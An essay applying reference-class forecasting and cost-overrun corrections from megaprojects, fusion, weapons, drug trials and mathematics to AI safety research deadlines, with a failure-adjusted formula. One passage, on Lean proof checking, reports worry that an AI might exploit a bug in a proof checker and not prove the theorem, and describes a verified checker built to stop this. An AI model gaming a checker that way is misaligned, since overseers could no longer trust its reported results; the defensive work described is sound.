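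Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok compared 25 road projects in Hong Kong with 863 similar ones elsewhere to work out suitable uplifts. Their work shows that a government can assemble a reference class, but it doesn't test whether the resulting forecasts came true.

### Comparisons with other methods

In most other tests, researchers take finished projects, calculate what the method would have predicted and compare that with what happened. Cantarelli and colleagues found that the method usually did better than conventional estimates, with some clear exceptions.

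Bayram and Al-Jibouri tested reference class forecasting on 420 public buildings in Turkey. It gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design was finished, while statistical models based on detailed estimates did better afterwards. This is consistent with the outside view being most useful when planners know little about the project. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that, on 23 construction projects, reference class forecasting outperformed two standard methods, one that extrapolates from progress so far and one that simulates risks. In their earlier study of a single project, however, it performed best only when the reference class closely resembled the project.

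Fridgeirsson looked at 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no pressing reason to adopt reference class forecasting, because the existing estimates were already fairly accurate. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) studied Australian road projects in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*. Combining reference classes with a fixed contingency was more accurate than using the fixed contingency alone, but assessing each project's risks in detail was more accurate still, though the sample was small.

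Themsen followed a Danish railway signalling programme over several years for *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* and found that the correction did not produce an accurate estimate. Themsen's explanation is that the people who apply the correction also have interests, so it can't be independent of the project's politics.

One often-cited result is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Oxford Global Projects lists studies of British offshore wind farms as evidence that the method makes projects more likely to finish on time and on budget. In one of these studies, as Cantarelli and colleagues describe it, projects were much more likely to do so if the developers increased the budget and extended the schedule. That is true of any project, because a later date is easier to meet. A useful test also has to check that the new date isn't later than necessary.

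Excessive caution can lead planners to reject worthwhile projects. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and it would not have improved the overall results.

### Which past projects are similar enough?

Every project belongs to many reference classes, and the corrected schedule can depend on which one the planner chooses. For a British government IT project planned to take 48 months, the international sample gives a 50% date of 48 months and an 80% date of 76 months. The British sample, with 36 projects, gives 72 and 115 months. Both classes are reasonable, but their 80% dates are more than three years apart.

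Narrowing the reference class makes its projects more alike but leaves fewer of them, a trade-off Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found in a study of 52 projects. A new kind of project has no past examples to form a class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, for example, so Brown, Lux and Cowan suggest comparing a proposed plant with other projects that were similarly new and complex.

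Defenders of the method can reply that statistics limit the choice of reference class. Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference between the overruns of bridges and tunnels, so it combined them, but it recommended a separate class for the cost of British roads. Researchers have also proposed numerical measures of similarity, so that planners can't just pick the cases they like. These help most when there are hundreds of projects to choose from. The alternative to an imperfect class is often no correction, and planners have reasons to believe that their project is unique.

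*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), written for an investigation into a tram line that overran, suggests comparing a team's own estimate with the outside view. The two should roughly match if the team has assessed its risks without bias. If they differ, the team should have strong, clear evidence of why its project is different.

### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's data

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied cost underestimates in transport projects in a paper titled "Error or Lie?". Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked its data, method and conclusions, and called the choice between error and lie a false one. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied with a critique of their critics. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, then argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport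 resulted from faulty methods.

Much of the disagreement is about which estimate to measure overruns from. Suppose a government approves a railway at £100 million, signs contracts for £130 million after changing the design, and finally pays £143 million. The overrun is 43% measured from the approved estimate but only 10% measured from the contracts. Flyvbjerg's side prefers the approved estimate because the government based its decision on it. Critics reply that the government bought a different railway from the one it approved, so the first estimate may not have been biased. Love and colleagues attribute most overruns to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting.

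The cause of overruns matters less for correcting a date than either side implies. An uplift will be about right as long as new projects overrun as much as old ones did, whether through optimism, dishonesty or changes of design. A biased sample would make the uplift wrong, and there is some evidence for the critics on this point. The British uplift for rail at a 50% chance of overrun was 40% in 2004, based on 46 projects, but the median overrun in the 2020 class of 355 is only 19%. Better estimating may explain part of the fall, but the first figure was probably too high. The equivalent figure for roads barely changed, from 15% to 16%, as the class grew from 172 projects to 977.

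The newer data have problems too. The rail sample ends with projects from 2011, and only eight of its schedules are British. The 2020 document gives the average overrun in the running costs of roads as 70% in one table and 23% in another.

### Spending the uplift, and planning around it

A project team that has extra money or time may use it. Cantarelli and colleagues worry most about compromises. If the data support an addition of 68% but politicians will accept only 20%, the addition may be too small to prevent an overrun but large enough to encourage expensive extras. In the 2026 Green Book, the Treasury says departments should typically not give the contingency to the project. They use it to estimate how much money the government may need, while the team works to the lower figure. A government could similarly hold the team to a schedule of 48 months but tell everyone who depends on the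 result to expect 58.

Sponsors can also lower their estimates to offset the uplift. A sponsor who wants to promise a railway in 48 months, and knows that officials will add 20%, can submit a plan for 40. If the railway takes 57.6 months, the recorded overrun is 44% of the submitted plan, compared with 20% if the sponsor had submitted 48 months. Once such projects enter the reference class, the uplift will rise, and the next sponsor has a reason to submit an even shorter plan.

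Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about how well the method works against deliberate understatement. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce both deliberate understatement and honest error if an independent body does the checking, because it relies on results and ignores planners' claims. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of bad estimates. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman, because they came from public projects under heavy political pressure.

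Both views are plausible, because an uplift corrects for lies as well as mistakes if sponsors keep lying by the same amount. It stops working if sponsors can choose the reference class, argue the uplift down or shorten the planned schedule to offset it. Cantarelli and colleagues therefore recommend that one team make the estimate and another apply the correction, and that organisations reward people for accurate forecasts.

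## Can the megaproject correction be used for AI safety forecasts?

Some AI safety work is similar enough to building a railway or an IT system that reference-class forecasting can help. But researchers may never solve some safety problems, and an uplift calculated from finished projects doesn't account for that possibility.

### Railways and research

Engineers know they can build a railway because others have, but nobody knows whether there is a method for aligning AI far more capable than people. A government that has started laying track usually finishes, whereas ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme less than eight months after publishing the schedule. People can also agree on the day a railway opens, but they may disagree for years about whether a model is aligned.

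Research targets can move, too. Suppose a team wants to detect deception in the newest models and has 48 months of work to do by today's standard. If AI progress adds a quarter of a month of work every month, the team needs 64 months, a slip ratio of 1.33. If it adds half a month, the team needs 96 months, a ratio of 2. If it adds a whole month, the team never finishes. The ratio depends on how fast the target moves, not on the length of the plan, so a steadily moving target would not make distant forecasts proportionally worse than near ones.

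A safety milestone resembles engineering when people know roughly what to build and can tell whether it works. Two of Anthropic's open goals meet both conditions: its central records of AI development, and its list of security improvements due on 1 July 2027. IT projects are a reasonable reference class for both goals. With the 58% uplift for IT, the date by which the security goal has an 80% chance of being met would be mid-April 2028. The date for a 50% chance would not change.

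Security against state-backed attackers fits the megaproject comparison less well, because attackers adapt to new defences. Finding flaws nobody has thought of, or aligning a superintelligence, is closer to discovery than to construction. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks was somewhere in between, because nobody had built such a good one before, but the company could measure its progress against human attackers.

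### Fusion power and weapons

Fusion power is a better comparison for problems that require discovery, because physicists have worked on it for decades without knowing whether it would be practical. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 and fitted a curve to them.

| Year | Expected wait for first power to the grid | Implied date |
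|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

No fusion plant has yet supplied a grid, so the slip ratio for the 1993 expectation is already above 1.7. If the 2023 expectation is right, the final ratio will be about 2.5. The expected date moved 19 years later in the first decade after 1993 and about ten years later in the second, but did not change in the third.

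These averages are weak evidence, because many of the 45 statements repeat the old joke about fusion. The one from 1986 is only a remark that commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". In a letter to Physics Today, a physicist with 60 years in the field remembers the predicted wait for a reactor growing from 10 years, when the research programmes were 10 years old, to 20 years, when they were 20 years old.

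Some steps towards fusion have come nearly on time. In 2010 Danny Hillis, founder of the Long Now Foundation, made a prediction about fusion for the end of 2020. The foundation treats it as having come true in December 2022, when an American laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put in, which gives a slip ratio of about 1.2. But a power station needs much more than one successful experiment, just as a tool that finds a planted flaw needs much more work before it can reliably find natural ones.

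Private companies are more hopeful than that history suggests, though less so than they were. The Fusion Industry Association (2024) reported that 88% of companies in its 2023 survey expected fusion power on the grid by the end of the 2030s. By 2026 the share was 71%, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*. Some of the fall may be because different companies answered. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes that recent breakthroughs could bring commercial fusion within 10 to 20 years. Most of these dates are still in the future, so we can't yet calculate slip ratios from them.

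Weapons programmes combine engineering with unproven technology. The US Government Accountability Office found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the largest programmes now expect to take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. It saw their persistent delays as a sign of "overly optimistic time frames". The Pentagon also has a faster route meant to take five years, but some programmes entered it with technologies that needed longer. According to ExecutiveGov, nearly half of 40 programmes on this route began with immature technology.

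A reference class of IT projects will probably be too optimistic for any safety forecast if the main safety method had not yet worked anywhere when the forecaster set the date.

Weapons programmes also show that money and a detailed plan don't guarantee a result. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes the most expensive programmes since 1990 as often failing to deliver anything usable. One example is a headset meant to give soldiers augmented reality in close combat.

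### Drugs that fail

Drug developers have some of the best data on failure, because regulators require them to test drugs in stages. About half of the drugs that enter human trials pass the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Fewer than a third of those pass the second phase, which is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works. Somewhat more than half of the remainder pass the third. Roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter trials reaches patients, typically after about ten years of trials and review. Someone who studied only approved drugs would learn how long successful development takes but not how often it fails.

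A safety team could break its own forecast into similar stages. Suppose it gives a new method a 50% chance of working on a small model, then a 30% chance of working on a leading model, and then a 60% chance of withstanding attempts to defeat it. The chance of passing all three stages is 9%, even though the chance of passing each one is at least 30%.

A forecast that somebody will solve a problem should allow less for failure than a forecast that one team will. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team could disband without making its problem any less solvable. If ten drugs for a disease each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Alignment methods are less independent, because many depend on the same kinds of training and testing, but trying several should still raise the chance that one works.

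### Famous problems in mathematics

Solving an open problem in mathematics is pure discovery, and one forecast shows how easily a reference class can be misused. In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling P versus NP by 2024. This problem, first posed in 1971, asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. They based the estimate on how long 18 solved problems had taken, leaving out problems that were still open.

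In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Hisano and Sornette used a larger set of 144 conjectures, 84 of which were still open. The data fitted a solution rate of about 1% a year, but they thought a firm conclusion wasn't possible because the data were too incomplete and the growth in the number of mathematicians mattered too much. Their best guess was that P versus NP had a 41% chance of being solved by 2024.

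That figure is also too high. A rate of 1% a year gives a 41% chance of a solution over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, but by 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years. For the remaining 12 years, the same rate gives about 11%. The problem was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation that AI would settle it.

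Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that half of notable conjectures remain open after 117 years, a resolution rate of about 0.6% a year. These two rates would give a famous conjecture a 2% to 4% chance of being settled within four years. That is probably too pessimistic for a typical safety problem, because conjectures become famous partly by remaining unsolved, while researchers tend to set deadlines for problems they think they can solve.

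In another way, the comparison is too favorable to AI safety forecasts. Hisano and Sornette count a conjecture as solved if somebody disproves it. A proof that some alignment method can't work would be valuable, but it would not provide the protection that forecasters predicted.

### Allowing for failure

The usual correction can be extended to include the chance of failure:

P(solved by *T*) = (1 − *q*) × *F*((*T* − *t*)/*h*)

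Here *t* is the day of the forecast, *h* is its horizon and *T* is any later date. *q* is the chance that the goal is never met, because it is impossible or people abandon it. *F*(*x*) is the share of successful projects that finished within *x* times the forecast duration. For example, *F*(1.5) is the share that took no more than 50% longer than forecast. The ordinary uplift for a railway assumes that *q* is zero.

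If a goal set on 1 January 2027 with a four-year deadline resembles engineering, we might give it a 10% chance of failure and use the overruns for rail, where the median slip ratio is 1.2 and 80% of projects have a ratio of 1.6 or less. If it resembles discovery, we might guess a 50% chance of failure, with a median ratio of 2 among successes and a ratio of 3.9 or less for 80% of them. Both calculations assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

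| Solved by the start of | Years allowed | Engineering inputs | Discovery inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 (the deadline) | 4 | 27% | 10% |
| 2033 | 6 | 66% | 18% |
| 2035 | 8 | 84% | 25% |
| 2039 | 12 | 90% | 35% |
| 2047 | 20 | 90% | 44% |

With the engineering inputs, the goal has a 50% chance of success by January 2032 and an 80% chance by May 2034. Without the 10% chance of failure, the 80% date would be June 2033. With the discovery inputs, the chance of success never reaches 50%, so no uplift is large enough to give a date that the team will probably meet. This result depends on our guess that the chance of failure is 50%. If we guess 20% instead and change nothing else, the chance of success reaches 50% in the spring of 2037, about ten years away.

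More data would improve that guess only slowly, because a problem that is still open may be either slow to solve or impossible. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with a patient who has not relapsed after three years, who might be cured or might relapse in the fourth. They have to follow patients until relapses have almost stopped, and AI safety has very few dated research goals old enough for this kind of follow-up.

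The formula can also be used to revise a forecast after its deadline. If the goal is still unmet after eight years, the chance that it will never be met rises from 10% to about 61% with the engineering inputs, and from 50% to about 67% with the discovery inputs. A long delay is stronger evidence that a project will never finish when projects of its kind usually finish quickly. A company that has taken twice as long as planned to install a monitoring system has probably given up or run into a serious obstacle, but a delay of that length may be normal for a research team.

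### Is AI making the old records useless?

These records come from research done by people, mostly at human speed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

Few people expected the proof so soon. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 with AI's help. Superforecasters had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

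AI had also solved many less famous problems. In October, OpenAI published results from an internal model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model made progress on 372 of them and fully solved 63% of those. It therefore solved about 6% of the problems it tried, roughly what the old rate of 1% a year would produce in six years. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Most of the problems were probably easier than the famous conjectures, so the comparison is rough, but a forecaster who relied on the historical rate in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

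If AI greatly speeds up safety research, correcting safety forecasts with slip ratios from railways, weapons and fusion could make them far too late. This objection is serious, and for some milestones it is right. AI agents have already improved other models' scores on ten kinds of bad behaviour within days. When a safety goal has a trustworthy test that is easy to run, recent results from AI-assisted research are better evidence than decades of results from before AI could help.

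But computers can check mathematical proofs, which they can't do for much safety research. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read carefully in a day. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that two independent checkers had accepted the full proof by that evening, one of them in under 28 minutes.

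The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed: the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiled, the code proved that exact statement, and every step was valid. Computers could do almost all the work of checking the last three. The first depended on human judgement, and experts had already carefully vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library.

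Alignment has no such formal statement. Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition of an aligned system, so an AI could produce a thousand proposed solutions in a week that people have no reliable way to choose between. Matching a formal statement to what people mean takes work even in mathematics. Four days after OpenAI released its results, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

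AI may make checking faster as well. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he responded by writing a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. He began this experimental work in July, and the checker was ready when Alpöge's proof appeared in November. Safety researchers could make similar progress on tests for AI models, but Breitner had the advantage of knowing exactly what a correct checker had to do.

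Speeding up research helps less when the results are slow to check. Suppose it takes two years to find a method for solving a safety problem and two more to confirm that the method works in real use. If AI makes the search ten times faster but confirmation takes as long as before, the whole project takes 2.2 years instead of four. This is a large improvement, but the project is still less than twice as fast.

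Faster AI progress can also raise the standard that safeguards have to meet. Basu and Sabin report that the speed of the advances in mathematics is a big reason some leading AI researchers doubt that future models should be released, or even used inside the companies. A safeguard that would have been good enough for the models of 2026 may be ready earlier than forecast and still be too weak for the models it has to control.

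Forecasters should also avoid counting the help from AI twice. Leike's four-year plan already assumed that an automated researcher would do much of the work, so AI speeding up research is not a reason to shorten it further. It would be a better reason to shorten a forecast that assumed only human researchers.

Williams mentions that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not generalise far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If so, the case for keeping the old records for other kinds of work is stronger. But AI's progress on measurable safety problems suggests that how far this intelligence generalises depends at least partly on whether people can score the results.

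### When the correction is worth making

For security upgrades, monitoring systems and other work with a familiar design, a corrected date is usually better than the raw one. Similar projects by the same organisation are a better basis for the correction once there are enough of them. For example, Anthropic's median slip ratio of 1.0 may describe its next goal better than a sample of railways does. But Anthropic has only eight closed goals, and Oxford Global Projects treats 20 as a minimum.

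For research with a clear test, a planner can run the failure-adjusted formula with several plausible sets of inputs to get a range of probabilities, then see whether the decision changes across that range. In the four-year example, both sets put the chance of success by the deadline below 30%, so a government relying on that date needs a fallback. But a plan that relies on having a safeguard by 2035 would look reasonable with one set, which gives an 84% chance of success, and reckless with the other, which gives 25%. The formula can't determine which set applies, so the planner would do better to look for evidence about which kind of problem it is.

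For the alignment of superintelligence, a corrected date such as "March 2031, with 80% confidence" would be too precise. Nobody has completed a similar project, AI is changing the speed of the research, and experts may not agree on what success would look like. A fair correction to OpenAI's date is "probably later than July 2027, and perhaps never."

### Should distant dates get larger uplifts?

A fixed percentage correction already adds more months to longer plans, and there is little reason yet to use a higher percentage for more distant dates. In the transport data, the apparent effect of length was no longer significant after analysts controlled for project type. A safety target that moves at a steady rate also delays long and short plans by the same proportion.

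A longer plan gives people more time to abandon it, so a planner should usually increase the chance of failure, *q*, with the horizon but leave *F* unchanged.

Distant goals also tend to be harder problems, which calls for a different reference class. A planner who has already moved a goal from the engineering class to the discovery class should not add a further uplift for its distance, because much of the apparent effect of distance may come from the difference between the two kinds of problem.
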